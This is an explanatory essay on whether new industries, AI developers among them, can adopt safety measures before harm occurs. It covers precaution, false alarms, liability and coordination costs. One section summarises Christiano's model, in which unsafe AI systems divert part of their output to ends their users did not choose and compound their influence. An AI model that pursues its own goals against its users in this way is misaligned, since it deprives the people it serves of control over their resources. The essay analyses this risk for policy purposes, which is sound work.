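# Whether new technology industries can adopt safety measures before harm occurs

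## What it means to act before harm

Most industries that handle something dangerous have tightened their safety rules only after a disaster. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) hope that the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems can make great progress in safety "without catastrophe as a necessary catalyst". Whether a young industry can do this depends partly on the facts and partly on what counts as acting before harm.

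### Before the harm, or only before the law

A company acts before harm when it adopts a safety measure before the harm it is meant to prevent has occurred in the company's industry. This definition applies to each measure and harm separately, so a company in an old industry can still act before harm. For example, people have been hurt in car crashes for a century, but a carmaker that protects its software against remote hijacking acts before harm if no such hijacking has yet hurt anyone.

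People tend to use words like "voluntary" and "proactive" for three different situations. Suppose a company that makes batteries for storing solar power at home is considering a switch that cuts the current when a cell overheats. In the first situation, nothing of the kind has ever burned, and only the engineers' knowledge of the chemistry suggests that it could. In the second, no home battery has hurt anyone, but laptop batteries have caught fire, or a home battery has smouldered overnight and gone out by itself (a near miss). A company that fits the switch in either of these situations acts before harm. In the third, home batteries have already burned down houses, but no law yet requires the switch. A company that fits it then is acting after harm, even if it does so voluntarily and years ahead of its rivals and the legislature.

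The difference matters because the obstacles differ. Where no harm has happened anywhere, the main difficulty is knowing what to guard against. In *Draft for comment*, an essay towards a philosophy of safety, Jason Crawford writes that a lot of progress in safety has come after people died and others worked out what went wrong. Acting earlier means using theory to identify risks before anyone has experienced them, and Crawford thinks there are limits to what theory can predict. At first, nobody guessed that X-rays, which people can't see or feel, might damage health.

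In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 collection of hazard histories, David Gee sorts cases of acting before harm by how much people know about the impacts. Under "risk", they know the possible impacts and their probabilities. Under "uncertainty", they know the likely impacts but not their probabilities, and under "ignorance", they know neither. "Prevention" ordinarily covers action in all three cases, but Gee uses it only for action against known hazards and calls action under uncertainty or ignorance "precaution".

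Precaution is sometimes possible even against a harm that nobody can yet name. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, from an earlier volume published in 2001, gives the example of artificial chemicals that persist in the environment and spread around the globe. Chemists could have worked out from the start that any harm from these chemicals would last for many years, which is a reason for care even when the specific harm is unknown.

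A near miss, or an accident in a neighbouring industry, makes it much easier to adopt safety measures before harm occurs, because there is an event to study and the remaining doubt is whether its lessons apply. Once harm has occurred in the industry itself, ignorance of the danger is a poor excuse, and a failure to act is more likely to result from concerns about money or doubts about the remedy.

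Some harms develop slowly, so an industry can cause them without anyone noticing. In many of the histories in the 2001 volume, decades passed between the first credible warning and effective action, and in some, more than a century. The European Environment Agency warns against mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm" when nobody has done the research. A firm that believes it is acting before harm may therefore be acting after harm has begun, and it has good grounds for its belief only if somebody has looked for harm.

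### Three routes to prevention

A firm can act alone, adopting a safety measure whether or not its rivals do. Several firms can also coordinate by adopting the measure together, through an agreement, a shared standard or a common body. The coordination cost is what they spend on negotiating, monitoring and enforcing the measure, plus the business they lose to firms that don't take part. A government can also require all firms to adopt the measure.

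A firm that acts alone needs nobody's consent, but its rivals' products remain as dangerous as before, and it has to absorb the extra cost of making its product safe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the difference in cost between the safe product and the best unsafe one the efficiency gap. A government can regulate the whole market within its borders if it knows what to require. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can build and keep enough technical expertise to examine AI systems on their own, or keep pace with the companies. They propose that private auditors examine the systems while public authorities set minimum requirements and punish negligent audits, much as in the auditing of company accounts.

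A single industry can take all three routes in turn. One battery maker might fit the switch, the trade association might then write it into a standard, and a legislature might later make the standard compulsory. Early norms can act as "soft law" in this way. Brundage and colleagues argue that what companies get used to disclosing now affects what regulators can realistically ask of them later.

When one firm adopts a safety measure years before the law requires it and most of the market does nothing, the industry can look early or late depending on whether one goes by the firm or the law. Gee gives the example of Johnson & Johnson, which in 1977 stopped using chlorofluorocarbons (gases that damage the ozone layer) in its aerosols, eight years before scientists discovered the ozone hole. He adds that the few responsible companies in the older histories sold products containing the hazardous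 substance but did not make the substance itself. That is roughly what one would expect, since a firm that buys an ingredient can usually replace it more cheaply than a firm whose business is making it.

### Why a firm might leave prevention to others

External harm falls on people who are neither the firm nor its customers, and the firm does not pay for it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the example of a home owner who lives near a factory's smokestack. The firm counts fuel and wages when it decides how much to produce, but not the neighbour's worse quality of life, so it produces and pollutes more than it would if it bore the whole cost.

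Economists have proposed two broad remedies. Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of the harm. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the parties might instead strike a bargain. A landlord could pay the factory to cut its smoke, and both would gain if the payment were less than the rise in rents but more than the factory's lost profit. According to Helbling, bargains of this kind need well-defined property rights, low transaction costs, and no uncertainty or hidden information. These conditions are hard to meet even for smoke, and they look nearly impossible to meet before an accident, because the future victims do not know they will be harmed and so cannot negotiate.

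Firms have a commercial reason to prevent harm that falls on their own customers. An airline loses customers if its passengers die in crashes, but a factory whose pollution drifts over strangers lacks that incentive. When an industry seems to have acted early, one of the first things to ask is therefore how much of the possible harm would fall on its customers. According to Gee, many industries did not act early because society as a whole bore most of the damage, while carrying on looked profitable.

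Free-riding, which means benefiting from others' safety spending without paying one's share, is a separate difficulty. It can arise even when every firm would gain from prevention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the conditions are that each member of a group benefits mainly from what the others contribute, a contribution probably costs the contributor more than it returns to them, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. Each member can then reason that the group will get the benefit anyway if the others pay, and that a single payment won't produce it if they don't.

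David Hume's example from the eighteenth century is still the clearest. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will collapse if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Suppose that every £10 spent on digging adds £30 to the value of the meadow, and that all the owners share the gain equally. With two owners, a man who spends £10 gets £15 back from his own digging, so he digs. With a thousand owners, he gets back three pence, even though each owner would get £30 if they all spent £10.

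The number of firms therefore matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when contributors are few and the good is important, contributing may be in a member's own interest. A young industry often consists of a handful of firms, which puts it closer to the two neighbours than to the thousand. But those firms may also be racing one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of the market for insuring AI developers, lists three reasons why these companies may take too little care. Safety research has high upfront costs and much of its benefit spills over to others; the race for market share unbalances research spending; and a single grave accident would damage the reputation of every company in the industry. This shared reputation gives each firm a reason to want the industry safe, but also a reason to hope that the others will pay for it.

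### Rules from inside the industry and the threat of rules from outside

Firms that want to stop free-riding without government involvement can try self-regulation, in which an industry sets and enforces its own rules without being legally required to. For example, the restaurants on one street might agree on kitchen hygiene standards, inspect one another's kitchens, and remove the approval sticker from the window of any restaurant that fails. Self-regulation requires rules that bind the other restaurants too, so a restaurant that only cleans its own kitchen is acting alone.

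This arrangement has two weaknesses. The inspectors are colleagues of the people they inspect, and a restaurant that dislikes the rules can stay out. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They also worry that if only some developers join, careful ones would pay for outside audits while less careful ones could make similar claims for less money, and the public would remain exposed to the weakest firms. If customers can tell careful firms from less careful ones and care about the difference, membership may pay for itself, and the problem shrinks. Whether they can and do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for restaurants, batteries and AI.

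The threat of regulation is the expectation that government will impose rules if an industry does nothing. An industry that adopts safety measures under this threat may still be acting before harm in the full sense, because the definition depends on when the harm occurs, not on the motive. But this does not prove that firms will prevent harm when government stays away, since they might not have acted without the threat. Expecting a law may also delay action, if firms would rather wait for the final text than pay for a measure twice.

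### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Researchers can use theory to work out what firms would do if they cared only about profit, and under which conditions prevention would be profitable. But theory cannot show that those conditions hold in a given industry, or that managers reason that way. In laboratory experiments, researchers can test how much people free-ride when real money is at stake. They also control the rules, so they can isolate the effect of one feature, such as group size. However, the participants are individuals playing for small sums over about an hour, not companies with shareholders.

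One well-documented case is enough to show that an industry can act before harm. Case histories are a poor guide to how often this happens, because historians choose which cases to study. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases or firms studied differ from those left out. The same problem affects the familiar claim that rules follow disasters. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) report that the claim is commonplace but that scholars have hardly examined it. They mention exceptions in both directions. Mass shootings in the United States have perhaps produced no significant change in regulation, while the acid rain programme of the 1990 Clean Air Act was adopted without a preceding crisis. However, their own volume studies cases in which regulation typically changed after a crisis, because they wanted to learn how it changes, not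 whether it does.

The same caution applies to figures drawn from the European Environment Agency's two volumes of case studies. Gee counts five of the 34 cases, about 15 per cent, as describing precautionary action, one of them only "arguably". This is not a success rate for industry, because all five concern action by governments. The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) also explains that the editors picked the second volume's topics with the help of advisers, and that most of the cases in both volumes are "false negatives", in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action.

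Successful prevention is also hard to see. If no house burns down, the battery switch may have worked, or the cells might never have overheated anyway. The agency calls a precautionary regulation that later proves unnecessary a "false positive". Its review of 88 alleged examples found that genuine ones were rare compared with false negatives. Even so, a history of early action needs some independent reason to think the danger was real, because a firm's spending on safety does not show that it prevented harm.

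Statistical studies of voluntary programmes avoid some of this by comparing many firms that joined with many that did not. They could show whether members did better on average, but not easily whether the programme was the reason, because firms choose whether to join. If careful firms join, the programme will look effective even if it changes nothing. If firms with poor records join to deflect criticism, it will look worse than it is.

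These results apply to AI only as far as AI resembles the earlier technologies in whatever produced the outcome, and that resemblance has to be argued for separately. The same limit applies to the preliminary lessons that *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) draws from commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. The AI companies' own record can be used without an analogy, but it is short, and outsiders see only part of it. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessment was voluntary, that only a few developers took part, and that assessors depended on the companies' goodwill for access.

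## The argument that a developer can act early and alone

If a single developer can prevent a harm through its own design choices, its industry does not have to wait for a disaster, a law or an agreement between rivals. This argument assumes that developers can foresee the hazard, that a remedy costs less to build in at the start than to add later, and that developers can either bear the cost or recover it. A developer that cannot foresee the hazard or pay for the remedy will not act. One that can do both can still act early if adding the remedy later would cost no more, but it has a good reason to wait.

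### Foreseeing the hazard

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge argued that while a technology is young, people can usually change it easily but know too little about its effects on society to justify the change. Once the effects are plain, the economy has come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his best-known summary of this "dilemma of control", which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, describes the late obstacle as political, because groups with an interest in keeping the technology have grown up around it by the time the risks are clear.

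Collingridge did not treat the dilemma as a strict rule that would make it nearly impossible to act before harm. He proposed several ways round it, which Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, think later writers have undervalued. He advised keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error, and keeping a technology "corrigible", or easy to correct. Many small production units, for example, are easier to change than a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling add that experience with similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even when nobody yet knows how the technology will behave.

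A developer can follow this advice without being able to identify the hazard. A maker of home batteries that leaves spare space in the casing can add protection later if a problem such as overheating appears. This is weaker prevention than fitting the right safeguard at the start, but it requires much less foresight.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that demanding foresight could be dangerous. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) argued that people become safer by making mistakes and correcting them. He held that first models are rarely reliable and that experience removes their faults. If developers had to guarantee in advance that a new thing would do no harm, he argued, they could do nothing new. He was certain that the steam engine would have failed such a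 test.

Wildavsky also argued that people can imagine far more harms than occur, and that guarding against all of them would make products so expensive that small firms could no longer compete. The large organisations that remained would all respond to danger in the same way. If that response were wrong, the result could be a catastrophe, and society would have already spent the resources it needed to recover. He called the ability to recover from unexpected trouble "resilience" and contrasted it with "anticipation".

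Wildavsky accepted some anticipation. In the letter, he described the choice as one of balance and recommended guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous harms. In his later book, *Searching for Safety*, he again accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but held that resilience was usually the better strategy.

Trial and error works best when mistakes are small, show up quickly and have an obvious cause. It works badly for a chemical that takes thirty years to cause disease. It also raises a question of fairness when strangers suffer the injuries that the firm learns from.

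Jason Crawford agrees with much of Wildavsky's view but wants more anticipation than industries have practised so far. His two reasons in *Draft for comment* are that more powerful technology can do more damage and that, as life becomes safer in general, it makes sense for people to tolerate less risk from new inventions. When a reader recommended Wildavsky's books to him, Crawford replied that the approach has one problem, which is that society cannot let the error happen when the risk is catastrophic. If the catastrophe destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to learn from it.

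Crawford also thinks that the people who build a technology are the most likely to spot its dangers first. His example is Kevin Esvelt, who had the idea of using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to build a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. Esvelt worked through how someone might misuse the idea before mentioning it even to George Church, the scientist he mostly worked with. But foresight does not always lead to action. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin's effect on bacteria, predicted early on that bacteria could become resistant to it, and doctors still prescribed antibiotics far too freely.

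The three writers disagree mainly about how many hazards are worth anticipating. Even if Wildavsky is right, a developer has a good case for acting when the harm would be severe and the developer knows how it would happen, but a poor case when the harm is only one of many that people have imagined.

### How often early warnings prove false

If most early warnings turned out to be wrong, a firm that acted on them would waste most of the money it spent on precautions. The European Environment Agency tested this concern by reviewing 88 alleged false alarms in government regulation. For its 2001 volume, the agency had invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but it received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, then looked for examples by searching publications and websites for terms such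 as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from four works, including one by Wildavsky, so the sample should have included many real false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner set two conditions for a false alarm. Regulators had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent) that the activity did not pose it. They sorted the 88 cases into six groups:

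| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

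The four false alarms were all American. The government required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not do so in people. Officials were slow to allow the irradiation of food. In 1971 they had farmers plant extra corn against a crop disease that did much less damage than they expected. The most serious mistake came in 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, so the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the injection, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among the vaccinated.

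Hansen and Tickner do not think these decisions were foolish at the time. Nobody could have known in 1977 that the rat result would not carry over to people. A developer can likewise act on good evidence and still pay for a safeguard it never needed. In the swine flu case, one member of the vaccine committee made a suggestion in line with Collingridge's advice, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The head of the disease control agency and a few colleagues reportedly rejected the idea because distribution would take too long. Most of the vaccine had come too late in the 1957 epidemic.

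The count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007), a reply in the same journal, raised the serious objection that the criteria behind the count could label even nonexistent risks "real". According to Cox, the count treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, for example, and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but stand by the finding that genuine false alarms are few.

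Four false alarms out of 88 cases is about 5 per cent, but 32 of the 88 are undecided. If all 32 proved harmless, and regulators had acted in all of them, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41 per cent. The low figure is therefore partly due to requiring strong proof of safety before calling an alarm false. That rule may be sensible for protecting public health, but it makes the figure a poor estimate of how often warnings are wrong.

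A different sample gives a much higher share of false alarms. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, reports his verdicts on 31 public controversies about health and technology from 1948 to 1971. Another researcher had picked the cases in the 1970s, and Mazur reassessed them a generation later, when more was known. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42 per cent) false. He counted warnings whether or not any government acted on them, so his sample is much like the warnings a firm has to judge for itself.

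Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often true than those from a government agent or a campaign group. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to whether it was true. A developer can use these clues, but only as a rough guide. Rachel Carson, for example, whose *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, wrote as a journalist and a citizen, without the backing of a research institution.

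Neither study measures how well companies judge hazards. Hansen and Tickner deliberately excluded cases in which a firm stopped an activity because of public concern or fear of liability, the kind of decision a developer acting alone has to make. The two studies do support a modest version of the premise, that credible scientific warnings are right often enough to deserve attention, but false alarms are common enough that the burden of the remedy also matters.

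### Whether early remedies are cheaper

Lock-in occurs when a design becomes expensive to change because other things depend on it. Factories have bought tools for it, suppliers make parts to fit it, and customers have learned to use it. Refitting, or adding a safeguard to existing products, becomes more expensive as more of them are in use. The same safeguard may need only a few changes to a drawing if it is added at the design stage.

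This comparison overstates the case for early action because it leaves out the chance that the remedy will never be needed. Suppose the cut-off switch for a home battery costs $2 to fit in the factory and $12 to fit in a customer's house. If the firm thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that its cells are dangerous, waiting costs an average of $1.20 per battery in refits, compared with a certain $2 now. Early fitting is then cheaper for the firm only if it also expects to pay an average of more than 80 cents per battery for fires that happen before the refit.

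Waiting can also make the safeguard itself cheaper. Table saws are a well-documented case, and they count against the premise. In the late 1990s inventors developed a mechanism that detects when a saw blade touches flesh, then stops and retracts the blade before it can cut off a finger. Robert Brundage (2020), in *Nobody Used This Design Back Then*, reports that it would have roughly doubled the cost of a tabletop saw, and that many manufacturers did not adopt it. (He is a lawyer who defends manufacturers, and his paper has nothing to do with *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author shares his surname.)

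Carmakers dealt with the same problem by phasing in electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power to help a driver keep control. Robert Brundage explains that a firm with many models cannot redesign them all at once, so it usually offers an expensive new feature as an option or puts it on premium models, whose buyers care less about price. The price has often fallen by the time the feature becomes standard, so the first firm to fit such a safeguard pays the most.

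Even an old technology can sometimes be changed. Meat producers had cured bacon with nitrites for centuries when scientists found that nitrites could react with other substances to form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. A ban would have been risky, because nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the reaction. According to Hansen and Tickner, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines within a year after the department began monitoring.

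The bacon makers probably adapted quickly because they only had to change the recipe. Customers eat each batch and buy another, so producers had no old bacon to repair, whereas a saw or a pickup truck stays in use for many years. The premise is therefore strongest for long-lived products whose safeguard is a matter of layout or design, and weakest for products that customers replace often and for safeguards that need an expensive new component.

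### When one firm will pay

A firm that foresees a hazard and knows a remedy still has to decide whether to pay for it. Economists usually consider the best level of safety to be the one that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. By this standard, some accidents are not worth preventing, because preventing them would cost more than the accidents themselves.

A firm bears part of the cost of accidents even if no law requires it to. In *On the Economics of Industrial Safety*, written in the 1970s, the economist Walter Oi pointed out that an accident at work can wreck machinery, interrupt production and force the employer to recruit and train a replacement. Workers who know that a job is dangerous also demand higher pay, so a safer employer can pay lower wages. Even if workers don't know about the risk, employers in safer industries have a reason to tell them about it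 and hire them away. These incentives protect workers but do not protect people who live near the factory.

A simple condition captures the firm's choice. Let v be what customers will pay for the safeguard, p the chance that a unit of the product without it causes an accident, L the damage the firm would have to pay for, and c the cost of the safeguard per unit. If the safeguard removes the risk completely, a firm that cares only about profit adopts it alone when

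v + pL ≥ c

Society also counts the external harm, H, so the safeguard is worth having when

v + p(L + H) ≥ c

Suppose a safeguard costs $8 per unit and customers will pay $3 extra for it. Without it, one unit in a thousand would cause an accident, and each accident would cost the firm $2,000 and outsiders $10,000. The firm would gain $3 from customers and avoid an expected $2 in accident costs (0.001 × $2,000). That $5 total is less than the safeguard's cost, so the firm declines it. Society would gain $3 plus $12 (0.001 × $12,000), or $15, which is nearly twice the cost. If research cuts the cost to $4, the firm adopts the safeguard without help from rivals or government.

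| Situation | Cost | Gain to the firm | Gain to society | Does the firm adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $8 | $5 | $15 | No |
| Research halves the cost | $4 | $5 | $15 | Yes |
| Courts make the firm pay $5,000 of the $12,000 damage | $8 | $8 | $15 | Just |
| Research halves the cost, but the firm thinks accidents are ten times rarer than they are | $4 | $3.20 | $15 | No |

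The last row shows how the premises depend on one another. A firm acts on its own estimate of the probability of harm, so poor foresight can make even a cheap remedy look like a bad investment. If managers have no idea of the probability, they cannot calculate whether the remedy is worth its cost.

The research also costs money. The cheaper safeguard brings the firm $1 more than it costs per unit, so a firm that expects to sell 100,000 units would spend at most $100,000 on the research. Society would gain $11 per unit, or $1.1 million in total. A $500,000 research project would therefore be well worth its cost to society, but no profit-seeking firm of that size would pay for it. This is an argument for public or shared funding of safety research, which can make a safeguard cheap enough for firms to adopt without a law.

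For the worst accidents, L may be only a small part of the damage, because a firm cannot pay out more than it owns or has insured. The law sometimes lowers this limit further. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the American nuclear industry must pay for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to it. The cap helps victims get money quickly but does not limit the harm an accident can cause. A firm that considers only its own losses therefore has the least incentive, relative to the damage, to prevent the worst accidents.

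### How large a cost difference society can manage

In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Paul Christiano makes the cost of safety central to a wider argument about AI. He measures that cost as an efficiency gap, comparing each system with the most efficient one that can do the same task. A safe system with 90 per cent efficiency gets nine-tenths as much done for the same money. He measures safety by the share of a system's output that serves its user's purposes rather than other ends the system is pursuing.

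In the simplest version of his model, output is proportional to efficiency and the user keeps a fixed share of it. A fully safe system at 90 per cent efficiency would give the user 90 units, while an unsafe one at 100 per cent efficiency that diverts a twentieth of its output would give the user 95. A user who cares only about returns would therefore pick the unsafe system, and the other five units would go to purposes the user did not choose.

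A productivity advantage compounds if people reinvest what they earn. Christiano estimates that a tenfold advantage would multiply the relative influence of unsafe systems by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. The lower figure is based on average economic growth and the higher one on the return on other investments. Continuous compounding gives roughly these numbers if other resources grow at 3.8 per cent a year in the first case and 7.7 per cent in the second. If unsafe systems began with a thousandth of all resources, they would hold about 3 per cent after ten years at the lower figure and about half at the higher one. For an advantage of only 10 per cent, the same calculation gives a rise in relative influence of 4 to 8 per cent in a decade.

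This is why Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a gap of 10 per cent but is unlikely to handle a tenfold one. Fairly mild pressures could close a small gap. Researchers generally prefer projects they think benefit people, which slightly hinders unsafe projects, and regulation would have to put them at only a slight disadvantage. A tenfold gap would call for tight controls almost everywhere, since even a small amount of unsafe investment would soon outgrow the rest. He would be surprised if governments could coordinate that well, and he points to their record on nuclear disarmament.

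For researchers, therefore, raising a safe system's efficiency from 10 to 90 per cent is worth more than raising it from 1 to 10 per cent, and going from 90 to 100 per cent matters less. At about twice the price of an ordinary saw, the flesh-detecting saw would have had an efficiency of roughly 50 per cent, between Christiano's two cases.

A gap small enough for society to manage can still be too large for a single firm to close. If the $8 safeguard in the earlier example were part of an $80 product, it would add only 10 per cent to the cost, but the firm would still decline it because it would get back only $5. Christiano claims that, at 10 per cent, a little outside pressure would probably be enough. His argument supports making safety cheaper to ease coordination and regulation, but it supports acting alone only where customers and liability cover the remaining cost.

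Christiano calls the model's measurements crude, says that many unsafe systems may not fit them, and warns against holding firmly to conclusions that depend on the details. The 10 per cent and tenfold figures are his judgements about politics, not results of the model. The model describes a gradual diversion of resources, so it is of little use for analysing a sudden accident. It also assumes that rivals have time to overtake one another. He notes that a developer able to gain a decisive lead within weeks might be able to use a safe system ten times less efficient than the alternative, so long as no competitor was close behind, but he thinks that situation unlikely.

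### How courts change the calculation

Courts control the liability part of the calculation, and they can use it to encourage or discourage precautions. A firm that ignores a sensible precaution may have to pay more after an accident. In US negligence law, doing what other firms do is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. The court in effect compared c with the damage the safeguard would have prevented.

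A voluntary standard can therefore acquire legal force without a new statute. If a respected body publishes a list of reasonable precautions, an injured person's lawyer can ask why the defendant did not take them. Kierans and colleagues argue that the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, could have this effect on AI developers. They also cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of a company's risk management can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. An early adopter might lower its own expected damages and, by showing that the precaution is practical, raise those of slower rivals.

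Robert Brundage, writing as a defence lawyer, describes a legal risk that discourages manufacturers from introducing safety features. He was Toyota's lead lawyer on appeal in the case he discusses most. In his view, a manufacturer that introduces a life-saving feature can expect to "be sued for not introducing it earlier". People injured by an older or cheaper model cite the new feature as proof that the company could have protected them. Airbags brought a wave of such claims until the US Supreme Court largely ended them in 2000, and stability control brought another.

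In the Toyota case, a man was severely injured when his 2005 pickup truck left the road. Toyota had offered stability control as an option on that model, and he had bought the truck without it. He and his wife argued that it should have been standard, citing Toyota's earlier decision to fit it to some of its cars and sports utility vehicles. Toyota replied that no competitor offered the feature on a 2005 pickup. The jury found for Toyota, and in 2018 the California Supreme Court ruled that juries may hear evidence of what the rest of an industry was doing. The court added that such evidence cannot settle the matter, since a whole industry may have been too slow.

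If this threat is real, the firm has to weigh the cost of lawsuits over its old products against the profit from its new ones. In the worked example, the cheaper safeguard earned the firm $1 per unit. In 2011 a US appeals court upheld a $1.5 million judgment for a man injured by a saw without flesh detection. An award of that size would cancel the gain on 1.5 million units.

But that case also weakens the argument for holding back. Many saw manufacturers left out the new mechanism, and some were sued because it existed and they had not used it. Robert Brundage gives examples of lawsuits but no figures on how often they succeed, and he names no company that withheld a safety feature for fear of them. The deterrent also depends on how many products a firm has already sold without the safeguard. A new company has sold few or none, but that number grows with each unit it sells without one, so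 fear of lawsuits gives it a reason to fit the safeguard early.

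## When coordination between firms costs too much

A safeguard that would lose money for a firm acting alone may be profitable if several firms adopt it together, because each firm also gains from its rivals' safety. Makers of home batteries, for example, might all sell more if no home battery ever caught fire. But reaching an agreement and keeping to it can cost the firms more than the agreement is worth.

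### What an agreement costs

Ronald Coase pointed out that polluters and their victims might strike a bargain, and he also explained why they often don't. In his 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost*, he noted that people who want to make a deal have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. These steps can cost so much that people give up on deals that would have benefited them all.

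Rival firms that want to agree on a safety measure face five problems. They have to agree on terms, which is difficult if their products differ. A battery maker whose cells rarely overheat, for example, will want a standard that its rivals find expensive to meet. They have to verify compliance, which is easy if an inspector can open the casing and look for a switch, but hard if the measure is a month of careful testing before release. They need a way to punish firms that break the agreement. They lose sales to firms outside the agreement that sell cheaper products. Finally, they face legal risk, because an agreement between rivals can look like a cartel.

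Negotiating costs can grow faster than the number of firms. Three firms that negotiate in pairs need three sets of talks, while ten firms need 45. A trade association reduces the 45 to ten, one with each firm, but somebody has to pay for it. Before anyone has been hurt, the firms may also disagree about whether the danger is real. An accident ends that disagreement, which may be one reason agreements so often follow disasters.

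### Ten firms and one safeguard

Suppose an industry has ten firms, and each can buy a safeguard for 8. An accident at any of them would frighten customers away from all ten, so each safeguard cuts every firm's expected loss by 2. A firm that acts alone pays 8 to gain 2, although its purchase gains the industry 20 in total.

If k firms agree to buy the safeguard, each member gains 2k before paying its cost of 8. A group of four breaks even, and a larger group comes out ahead. If coordination costs each member another 5, the total cost per member rises to 13, and the group needs at least seven members to come out ahead.

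| Members | Gain to each member | Left after paying 8 | Left after paying 8 and coordination cost of 5 | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0 | −5 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | −3 | 10 |
| 7 | 14 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 7 | – |

Outsiders do better than members, so every firm would like the others to form the group without it. A firm that leaves a group of eight gains 14 instead of 3, because the remaining seven still have a reason to continue. But a firm that leaves a group of seven gains nothing, because the remaining six would lose money and stop. The agreement therefore tends to settle at seven members, with a total gain to the industry of 49 instead of the 70 it would get if all ten joined. This assumes that the remaining six would stop. If they have already built the safeguard into their factories, they would continue, so one of the seven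 may leave too.

Losing business to firms outside the group makes agreement even harder. Suppose the cost of 5 covers only negotiation, inspection and legal costs, and each outside firm also takes business worth 1 from each member. Seven members would lose 2 each, and the group would need an eighth member.

The example counts only the firms' own losses. If most of the harm fell on outsiders, each safeguard might save each firm only 1. Even with all ten firms in the group, each would then pay 13 to gain 10, so they would not agree, no matter how many outsiders the safeguards protected. An agreement can prevent free-riding among firms, but it does not make them account for harm to outsiders.

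### Small groups and lasting agreements

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually provide less of a shared good than their members would like. Members free-ride, as Hume described, and larger groups cost more to organise. Olson's main exception was a group in which one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. If one of the ten firms had half the market and bore half the losses, it would buy its own safeguard for 8 because it would gain 10. The small firms would benefit without paying, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

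Olson thought large groups need "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. For example, a trade association might offer its members cheaper insurance. In the ten-firm industry, a firm that joins pays 13 and gets back 2 from its own safeguard, so an insurance discount worth more than 11 would make joining worthwhile whatever the other firms did.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people sometimes manage better than this theory suggests. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries. In the Turkish town of Alanya, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. They eventually listed the spots, drew lots for them, and moved one place along each day so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. Monitoring took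 almost no effort, because a fisher who found somebody else in his spot had a strong incentive to complain.

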